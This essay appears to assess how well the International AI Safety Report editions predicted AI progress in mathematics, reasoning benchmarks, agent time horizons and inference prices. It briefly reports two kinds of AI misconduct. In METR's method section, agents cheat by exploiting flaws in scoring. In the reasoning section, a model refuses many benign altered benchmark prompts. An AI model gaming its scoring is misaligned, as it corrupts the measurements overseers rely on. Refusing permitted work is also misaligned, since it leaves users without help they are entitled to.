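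Less famous results are better evidence on this point. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which took a single prompt each, according to Torres. A single prompt leaves a person little room to supply the idea for the proof. An expert can still help by choosing a problem that is ready to be solved, but that is different from solving it.

Whether these proofs contain "entirely novel complex ideas" depends mostly on how strictly one reads "entirely". The proofs are complex, and they are new by the standards of a mathematical journal, since nobody had proved the theorems before. But the unforced Navier–Stokes proof follows an expected path, and the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so a critic could say that the AI recombined existing ideas on an enormous scale.

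The same is true of most great human proofs. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, depended on decades of work by others, but few mathematicians would deny that it contained new ideas. If "entirely novel" excludes Wiles's proof, the interim report's statement was also true of people, and policymakers could learn nothing about AI from it. Under any definition that people sometimes meet, AI working with experts had also met it by the autumn of 2026. Given the 377 results, AI can probably also do so with very little help, at least on easier problems.

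The 2026 edition's wording is easier to judge. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis requires novel insight, since nobody had found one in the previous 167 years. The length of the code suggests that it also requires heavy compositional reasoning, and would even if the code ran to 76,000 lines rather than 17 million. The interim report had raised a related doubt, citing theoretical work which suggested that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, had basic limitations in combining reasoning steps. Bengio wrote that it was unclear how much these limitations mattered in practice. In mathematics, they have mattered less than many sceptics expected.

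### Why mathematics moved first

AI has an advantage in mathematics over most other fields because a computer can check whether an answer is right. This helps both in training a model and in using it.

Developers train a model by giving it many problems and rewarding it for correct solutions, a method known as reinforcement learning. In most fields someone has to judge the solutions, which is slow and expensive. In mathematics a program can compare the final number with the known answer or check a proof written in Lean. The model can practise on as many problems as the developer can pay for and learn from its own successful attempts.

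When the model is working on a new problem, a checker stops small errors from adding up. Suppose a model gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time. A chain of 1,000 unchecked steps is then completely correct with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model tries again, the model needs about 1,010 attempts to get through all 1,000 steps. Real proofs are harder than this, because a step can be valid and still lead nowhere. But the calculation shows how a system with the weakness described in the January edition, more errors as the number of steps grows, could produce a very long correct proof.

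Human checking is much slower. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models, as Torres recounts.

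Open problems also avoid two of the doubts about benchmarks. A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written, and a proof's validity does not depend on whether the model "really" reasons.

The International AI Safety Report gave much of this explanation in January 2025. Section 1.3.3 noted that models could learn very successfully from AI-generated data in fields where a computer can formally check the output, such as mathematics and programming. It was unclear whether the method would work in other fields. In medical research, checking one answer may take an experiment lasting months or years. The progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about fields where answers can't be checked quickly and reliably.

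### The four questions

The interim report's statement about novel ideas was defensible but open to dispute when Bengio published it. In December 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch had used a language model to find a larger "cap set" (a collection of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than anyone had found before. The set was a new mathematical object, but it is hard to call it a complex idea, because the system found it by generating and testing enormous numbers of short programs.

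The same difficulty affects the date when the statement stopped being true. The 2026 edition reported that AI had discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs, which is in tension with its claim about novel insight. A generous scorer could count that work, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve of May 2025, and conclude that the interim statement held for 12 months. The table uses September 2026, when the evidence became hard to dispute.

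| Statement | True when published? | Time to overturning | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can solve "textbook" problems (interim report) | Yes | Still true, but a poor guide to the upper limit within 2 months, after the olympiad silver | Too low |
| Cannot develop "entirely novel complex ideas" (interim report) | Probably | Almost 28 months | Too low |
| Can solve textbook problems "up to a graduate level" (January 2025 edition) | Yes, but olympiad results already went beyond textbook problems | Still true, but a poor guide to the upper limit from the start | Too low |
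| Cannot solve problems needing "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" (2026 edition) | Probably | 7 months | Too low |

The two statements about what AI could do are the better test of bias, because they might have been too generous. They were not.

The interim report's warnings were general, but later editions were more specific. The January edition pointed to the method that then drove much of the progress, letting models work through a problem in long chains of reasoning. The 2026 edition also gave a date, reporting that experts expected major progress in reasoning-based problem-solving by 2027–2028. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, before that period began.

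## Reasoning tests and the late note about OpenAI's o3

Outside mathematics there is seldom a proof to check, so researchers judge AI's reasoning with tests, and they disagree about what those tests measure. Section 2.2.2 of the interim report concedes that researchers use the word "reasoning" loosely, but it still states flatly that there was "a general consensus" that AI at the time "falls short of human-level reasoning abilities".

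One reason for doubt was the Transformer's "fundamental limitations" in combining reasoning steps. In section 2.4.1, Bengio reported broader doubts from sceptics, who thought AI lacked causal reasoning, common sense, a flexible model of the world and the ability to abstract from a few examples. They thought "scaling alone", meaning more computing power and more data, would not fix this. Bengio added that if AI needed a major conceptual breakthrough, that "could take many years". Other researchers expected more computing power, with perhaps moderate new ideas, to bring AI to a broadly human level on most mental tasks.

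The January 2025 edition, published eight months later, dropped the consensus sentence from its chapter on capabilities. It quoted a narrower claim, that AI systems "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning", and described expert opinion on that claim as mixed. The edition's test results were also mixed.

### Science questions and small kiwis

The encouraging results came from GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that people without a doctorate in the subject usually get wrong, even with internet access. GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, and o1-preview scored 70% that September, matching experts with a doctorate in the subject. Bengio attributed part of the last increase to o1-preview's long "chain of thought", the written reasoning in which it can try several approaches before answering.

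OpenAI reported a score of 87.7% on GPQA Diamond for o3 in December 2024, and Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The test has 198 questions, so Gemini got about 16 wrong. That left the models of 2026 little room to improve on the score, though they could still lower the price per question.

The discouraging results came from much easier problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant clauses to primary-school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

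With such clauses added, o1-preview's score fell from 94.9% to 77.4%. The January edition gave this as a 17.5% drop, but it is a drop of 17.5 percentage points, and wrong answers became more than four times as common. Bengio called the added sentences "obviously irrelevant", which makes the models look worse than they were, because Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen clauses that seem to matter. Still, a careful child would have counted the small kiwis. Several models kept making the mistake even after seeing eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem.

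Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Part of their evidence, that scores fell when they changed only the names and numbers in a problem, has since weakened. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated that test on 20 models with downloadable weights and found a statistically significant change in only eight. In four of those, the larger numbers in the new versions explained the change. The paper did not retest the effect of irrelevant clauses, so it does not affect the kiwi result.

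Small models still have this weakness. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems in Bangla and found that distracting details lowered small reasoning models' scores by 14 to 20 points, even though these models wrote about five times as much working as ordinary models. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a small Qwen model gave far more attention to the distracting words when it got a sum wrong than when it got it right.

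*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the possible causes. When models reasoned step by step, neutral filler containing a number lowered their scores by about 5 points, and a misleading clause that looked like an instruction to calculate lowered them by about twice as much. Filler without digits had no measurable effect, so the extra length alone did not cause the drop.

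Nobody appears to have published the same test on the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which altered the text of competition problems in 13 ways. The leading commercial models largely kept their accuracy, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Reasoning models with downloadable weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Scrambling the text is different from adding a misleading clause, so these results only indirectly suggest that the best models have mostly stopped making the kiwi mistake.

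### The Chair's note

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, fifteen days after the evidence cut-off for the January edition and forty days before publication. Bengio added a note in response, and footnotes in the summary boxes on current and future capabilities refer readers to it.

According to the note, which Bengio wrote as Chair, o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On some of these tests it beat many human experts, though not all. It also made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that, until shortly before, "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach".

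Bengio took the results as evidence that AI progress "may remain high or even accelerate". The results suggested that giving a model more computing power for each problem could overcome earlier limitations. That makes a model more expensive to run, but researchers were already cutting the cost, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when it released R1 in January 2025. Bengio also wanted to know how much AI developers' own use of AI would speed up their work.

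The note is more tentative about risk. There was no public information about how o3 handled open-ended real-world work, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new dangers. Bengio, the report's Chair, asked people to read its risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities since the report was written".

The chapters on capabilities contain no statement that the abstract reasoning test was beyond AI. Section 1.3.2 of the January edition, written before the o3 announcement, even lists it among the difficult tests on which some systems had done well. Readers know about the misjudgement only because Bengio disclosed it. Other contributors may have had similar expectations that were not included in the report.

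### What o3 did

The test was ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every square correct. For example, the first grids might contain green outlines, and the rule might be to colour the spaces they enclose yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

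People find these puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024.

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives o3's results on 100 unpublished puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at about $4,560 a puzzle. Paying a person costs about $5 a puzzle. The o3 costs are later estimates based on the price of a related model, o3-pro. Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cost of the larger run was undisclosed at the announcement.

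In the ARC Prize article, Chollet argued that earlier language models stored millions of small procedures and retrieved the one that best matched a prompt, so they failed when a puzzle needed a new procedure. Chollet could only infer how o3 worked, but thought that it put together a new procedure for each puzzle by searching through many possible chains of thought, probably with another model judging which were promising. This bears on the argument about scaling because, on Chollet's account, extra computing power alone would not have enabled GPT-4 to do the same.

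There were reasons to be cautious about o3's result. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The larger run still failed about 9% of a public set, including puzzles that people find straightforward. The test had seemed too hard for language models, but other kinds of programs had done better. Years earlier, simple brute-force search could solve up to half of the puzzles, and by December 2024 a large combination of contest entries that used little computing power scored 81% on the private set.

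### Two harder tests

Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on a forthcoming second version of the test. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3%, although this was for the version of o3 that OpenAI had released by then, not the one tested in December.

| Test | Launch | Task | Early score | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Work out a rule from a few examples | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
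| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with harder rules | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn an unfamiliar game by playing it | Under 1% (best models at launch) | 70.3% standard setup, 100% adapted setup |

Every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle had been solved by at least two members of the public, though this doesn't show that a typical person would solve them all. ARC Prize (2025) reported that by December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6% at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle. Eleven months later, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 93% in ARC Prize's table of results.

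ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with simple turn-based games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player has to explore, work out the aim, learn how the game behaves and plan a series of moves. People could solve every game. In the middle of the year, ARC Prize (2026) still described the games as hard for AI. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

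ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model, which came out in September, a score of 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's software. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* summarises the critics' case. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.

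The headline is too harsh. The adapted setup gave Astra no hints about the games, and it let the model keep its train of thought, as human players do. The higher score is therefore the better evidence of whether AI can learn an unfamiliar task at all. The standard setup is still the fairer way to compare companies, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to pass under it. The gap between the two scores was smaller for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026, and 97.72% in ARC Prize's table.

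On the adapted setup, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who finished it. The test's designers had underestimated AI too, because they expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI even after it could complete the games.

### Training for the test

Sceptics can argue that companies optimise for famous tests, so a rising score may show practice instead of reasoning. The fall from 87.5% to 3% is weak evidence for this, even though people had no comparable trouble with the second test. Puzzles chosen to be easy for people and hard for current AI will almost inevitably produce a low first score. The time AI then takes to score well is better evidence. Language models took five years on ARC-AGI-1, about a year and a half on ARC-AGI-2, and six months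 on ARC-AGI-3.

Practice on similar puzzles probably explains some of that acceleration, because developers knew what to expect and could train on published examples. But practice cannot easily explain all of it, because the scored games were not public and each has its own mechanics to discover.

ARC Prize has responded to over-optimised tests by building new ones. In 2024 Chollet proposed that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. After Astra, ARC Prize still declined to call the model generally intelligent, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Neither is easy for ordinary people, which suggests that good puzzles of the old kind are getting harder to find. But such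 puzzles still exist. The best models made mistakes on questions that people find easy in Google's Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026.

### How the judgements on reasoning held up

The interim report's consensus sentence was true in May 2024, when the best models were far behind people on ARC-AGI-1 and behind experts on GPQA Diamond. How long it stayed true depends on the kind of reasoning. o1-preview caught up with experts on science questions within four months, and o3 came close to people on ARC-AGI-1 after seven. Models took until September 2026, about 28 months after publication, to learn an unfamiliar task without instructions.

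The last date is the fairest for judging the whole statement, because the sceptics' list of missing abilities included flexible models of the world, and ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to that. If the judgement was wrong, it underestimated AI's abilities. Someone who takes "human-level" to mean never failing where people succeed can still defend it, but it could hardly be called a general consensus any more.

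In the interim report, Bengio also warned that many researchers were trying to improve "system 2" reasoning, the slow and deliberate kind, and that success could matter for managing risk "in the coming years". He was right to focus on this, and o1 appeared four months later.

Bengio reported the sceptics' position accurately, and the sceptics were half right. Bigger models alone did not solve the puzzles, as Chollet also argued. But the remedy, training models to reason at length, came from within deep learning and took months. It is debatable whether this was a major conceptual breakthrough, so the warning about "many years" is hard to call wrong.

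The January edition's finding about irrelevant sentences was true at the closing date, 5 December 2024, and remained true for small models at least 20 months after publication. The doubts it reported about abstract reasoning were also fair at the closing date, but the o3 results weakened them before the report was published.

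## Programming agents and multi-day projects

The puzzles and games in ARC Prize's tests take people minutes, but most jobs take far longer. The January 2025 edition listed "multi-day programming or research projects" among the things AI could not do, the first time an edition had included a length of time in that list. Programming provides the best evidence on this item because researchers have timed people and AI agents on the same tasks.

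### From short programs to half-hour tasks

The interim report credited AI only with writing "short computer programs", and agents were still mostly a future prospect. In section 2.4.1, Bengio wrote that many researchers were trying to unlock or improve "autonomous agent" abilities.

By the January edition, the report's description had changed from programs to "small- to medium-sized" software tasks. Bengio wrote in section 1.2 that agents usually completed simpler tasks but failed at long or complicated ones.

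The 2026 edition said that agents could reliably (four times out of five) finish some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It still listed multi-day projects among the things AI could not do, but dropped the words "programming or research". Section 1.2 added that reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible", and that a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an agent's whole task.

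### The evidence behind the January edition

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent gets a project's code and one report or request, edits the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people checked for quality, the best score rose from 22% in April 2024 to 45% in August. The January edition also reported 41% for OpenAI's o1. Although o1 came out later, it scored below the August record, probably because the August leader used more elaborate supporting software, known as scaffolding, with its model.

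After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, a commenter on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best SWE-bench score at about 75%. But the score is not expressed in units of time, so even a perfect one would not show whether an agent could work through a project lasting several days.

Two other studies addressed that question more directly. In one, agents built on GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 77 tasks, from exploiting basic website flaws to training machine-learning models. They completed nearly 40%, about the same share as people given 30 minutes per task. Seven of the tasks imitated difficult AI research, and o1 made some progress on two of them but finished neither.

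In the other study, agents and expert engineers worked on the same open-ended problems in AI research engineering. The agents did better when given two hours or less, and the people did better when given eight hours or more. Bengio's main text says that agents performed comparably to people on eight-hour tasks, which rates the agents higher than the caption of the accompanying chart does. The 2026 edition followed the caption. On either account, the best agents of late 2024 fell behind people after about a day's work at most, so the statement about multi-day projects was well founded.

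### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure in March 2025 that does have a unit of time. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions, and a program can score the result.
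2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two people who need two hours and eight hours give a task length of four hours. Where nobody has produced a reliable time, METR estimates one.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
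4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

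For GPT-5, tdo gives a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which puts b at about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would complete roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks and would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. The length of task GPT-5 can handle therefore depends heavily on the success rate a user needs, though the 99% figure is a long extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would need many more short tasks and would be very sensitive to a few broken ones.

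The "time" in "time horizon" is how long a task takes people, which is used as a measure of its difficulty. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

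METR's human times also come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who knows the code would often finish sooner, so a task that METR lists as two hours may take less time for the person whose job it is.

### Two years of measurements

| Model | METR's result published | 50% horizon | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | Just under 1 hour | Published accounts give 50 to 59 minutes |
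| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes at 80% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes at 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours | Larger set of tasks from here on |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | At the limit of what the tasks could measure |
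| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | New, longer tasks, with mostly estimated human times |

The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and include METR's March correction, which lowered the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. The last row comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

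The growth rate has also risen. METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the long-run doubling time at almost the same figure, 196 days, but found a doubling every 4.3 months for models released since 2023. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about that release, calculated that recent models' horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate Faisal gives for November 2026.

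METR warns against trusting the individual numbers. By May 2026 its page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from less than a day's work to more than a week's. METR's David Rein called the estimate "extremely noisy", Understanding AI reports. Earlier figures also relied on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which nearly all the progress of 2025 took place.

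The doubling time is more certain than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the November 2026 horizon of a working week, taken as 40 hours, is too high by that factor, the true horizon is about 17 hours, still just over two eight-hour days. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's better testers tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

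Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier for AI than one from thirty minutes to five hours.

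This affects how to read the 2026 edition, because much of the rise it reports, from under ten minutes to half an hour, falls in the easier range. Growth then continued at least as fast in the harder range, where a reader might have expected it to slow.

### Several hours by 2027, several days by 2030

The two figures in the 2026 edition imply a growth rate. From ten minutes to half an hour in a year is a threefold rise, so

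doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 7.6 months,

close to METR's original seven. An eight-hour day is 16 times half an hour, which is four doublings, or about 30 months. Counting from December 2025, when the edition's evidence closed, agents would manage a full day's task at 80% success in about June 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same four doublings take just over 14 months and end in February 2027.

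The International AI Safety Report projected that if the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Another passage in section 1.3 gives 2027–2028 for the several-hour tasks. These projections assume an 80% success rate, so they can't fairly be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week, which presumably assumes a 50% success rate like METR's other headline figures.

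A critic's numbers allow a rough estimate of the time horizon at 80% success for late 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives those internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, so the extrapolated horizons were about nine and six hours on METR-style tasks.

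If task length had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025, it would have reached only about two hours by December 2026. On clean test tasks, agents reached "several hours" slightly before the edition's date and handled tasks three to four times as long as the trend implied. At the recent pace, they would reach three working days at 80% success in 2027 instead of 2030.

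The projection was not strictly wrong, because it was conditional on the trend continuing at the stated rate, and the trend did not. But Bengio and colleagues could have given a range. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report had already noted that progress might have sped up. Firmer evidence came too late for them, since METR published *Time Horizon 1.1* only five days before the edition appeared.

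People who followed the numbers closely were also surprised. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

### Clean tests and messy work

Real projects come with half-stated requirements, colleagues to consult and old code that nobody fully understands, and METR's tasks leave out nearly all of this. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when a program checked the output. SWE-bench has the same weakness. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that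 had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions.

The best-known evidence against relying on test scores is a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to make them faster and afterwards still believed it had. Earlier studies cited in the January edition had found productivity gains of 8% to 56% from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, with less experienced programmers benefiting more.

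Two differences help reconcile the trial with the rising time horizons. The programmers in the trial knew their code very well, whereas METR's horizons compare AI with people new to the code. An agent can beat a newly hired contractor on a two-hour task and still slow down the person who wrote the program. The trial also measured how much AI helped a person, not what an agent could finish alone.

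METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to the results, dated 24 February. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result clearly ruled out zero effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and some kept the tasks on which they expected it to help most out of the trial. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about the agents of late 2026, but the later trial does not establish a large speed-up either.

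Tests on actual office work from the autumn of 2026 give optimists more reason for doubt. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of general capability.

Naam's comparison is the most serious objection, because the short horizons come from companies that have an incentive to report long ones. Nine or sixteen minutes at 80% success is less than the half hour that the 2026 edition reported for test tasks a year earlier. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

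Even so, a short 80% horizon does not show that agents fail at long projects. If they fail mostly because instructions are unclear, their success rate will barely fall as tasks get longer. In METR's formula, with a slope (b) of 0.3, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes gives a 50% horizon of about 27 hours. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's data look like this, but the 80% horizon alone is not enough to distinguish an agent that fails much more often on tasks over 16 minutes from one that misunderstands a fifth of its assignments, whatever their length.

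METR's November update tackled part of the problem with tasks that call for judgement and matter for automating AI research. METR examines the pace of that research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In one of the update's tasks, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to use, but the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

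Models' judgement also improved somewhat. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, but Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was now "borderline above the bar". There are still too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for judgement.

### When the statement about long projects stopped holding

In May 2026, METR published a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That is two working days, so the statement, read literally, held for 15 months after the January 2025 edition. But the result was at the edge of what METR could measure, and it meant that the model succeeded about half the time on tidy test tasks, whereas the statement is about real work.

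OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 was a substantial project that took thousands of agents more than three days. People chose the problem and may have supplied the general approach, but the agents executed the project, which is what the statement was about. The proof is unlikely to have been luck, because OpenAI produced 377 further results in October. September 2026 is therefore the best estimate of when agents could execute research projects whose results a computer can check.

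GPT-6 Astra's week of work makes it likely that agents can finish some multi-day programming jobs if the instructions are complete and the tests are good. But the statement still describes the average company project in December 2026 fairly well.

| Statement | True when published? | Time to overturning | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can write "short computer programs" (interim report) | Yes | Still true, but a poor guide to the upper limit within 3 months, after SWE-bench Verified reached 45% | Too low |
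| Can do "small- to medium-sized" software tasks (January 2025 edition) | Yes | Still true, but a poor guide to the upper limit within 13 months, after the 12-hour result | Too low |
| Cannot independently execute "multi-day programming or research projects" (January 2025 edition) | Yes | 19 months for checkable research; not clearly overturned for everyday programming | Too low |
| Cannot independently execute multi-day projects (2026 edition) | Yes | 7 months, on the same evidence | Too low |
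| Several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, if the trend continues (2026 edition) | The condition failed, because growth sped up | Does not apply | Too low on test tasks, too high so far on office work |

In the first full edition, in January 2025, Bengio noted that longer chains of thought could bring advances in software engineering and planning, which is largely what happened. Alongside the projection in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cautioned that an 80% success rate was probably too low for many workplaces, and that the test tasks lacked the incomplete information and shared work of real projects. Evidence from Epoch, OpenAI and Google supports both warnings. However, Bengio and colleagues did not warn that horizons might double faster than every seven months.

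## The price of running AI models

How far agents like these spread depends partly on what they cost to run. Section 2.3.1 of the interim report described rising total costs. Companies needed much more computing power for inference because AI had many more users, and OpenAI was reportedly spending $700,000 a day on inference in April 2023. The capabilities chapter also gives figures for how much computing power a dollar buys, but not for how the price of a fixed level of capability was changing.

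In the January 2025 edition, Bengio reported that the price of running AI models had fallen by orders of magnitude, with the cost of generating a million words dropping from about $25 in 2022 to almost $1 in 2023. The Chair's note contrasted the added cost of "inference scaling" (using more computing power for each problem) with the savings shown by DeepSeek's R1.

### Three quantities called "price"

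AI companies charge by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word. People use "the price of AI" for at least three different quantities:

- **Price per token** is what a provider charges for, say, a million tokens from a particular model.
- **Cost of a fixed score** is the least anyone has to pay to reach a given result on a given benchmark, using whichever model does it most cheaply.
- **Cost per task at the frontier** is what a customer pays to have the best current model do a piece of work.

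*MALBO* (2025), a paper on choosing models for teams of agents, gives the formula that connects token prices to the final bill:

cost of a task = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

The text a reasoning model generates while working through a problem is billed as output, so two models with the same token prices can cost very different amounts to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 had similar token prices, but running a standard set of benchmarks cost $817 with Sonnet and $1,888 with Grok. Qwen-3 had a lower token price than Sonnet, but the same benchmarks cost more to run with it, at $934.

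The price per token falls partly because hardware improves. The interim report put the gain in computing power per dollar at roughly 30% a year. The price also falls because small models can now do what only large ones could before. In 2021, GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), cost $60 per million tokens and scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. By September 2024, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 64% and cost 8 cents, according to price data from Epoch AI. Providers may also accept thinner profit margins when competitors appear.

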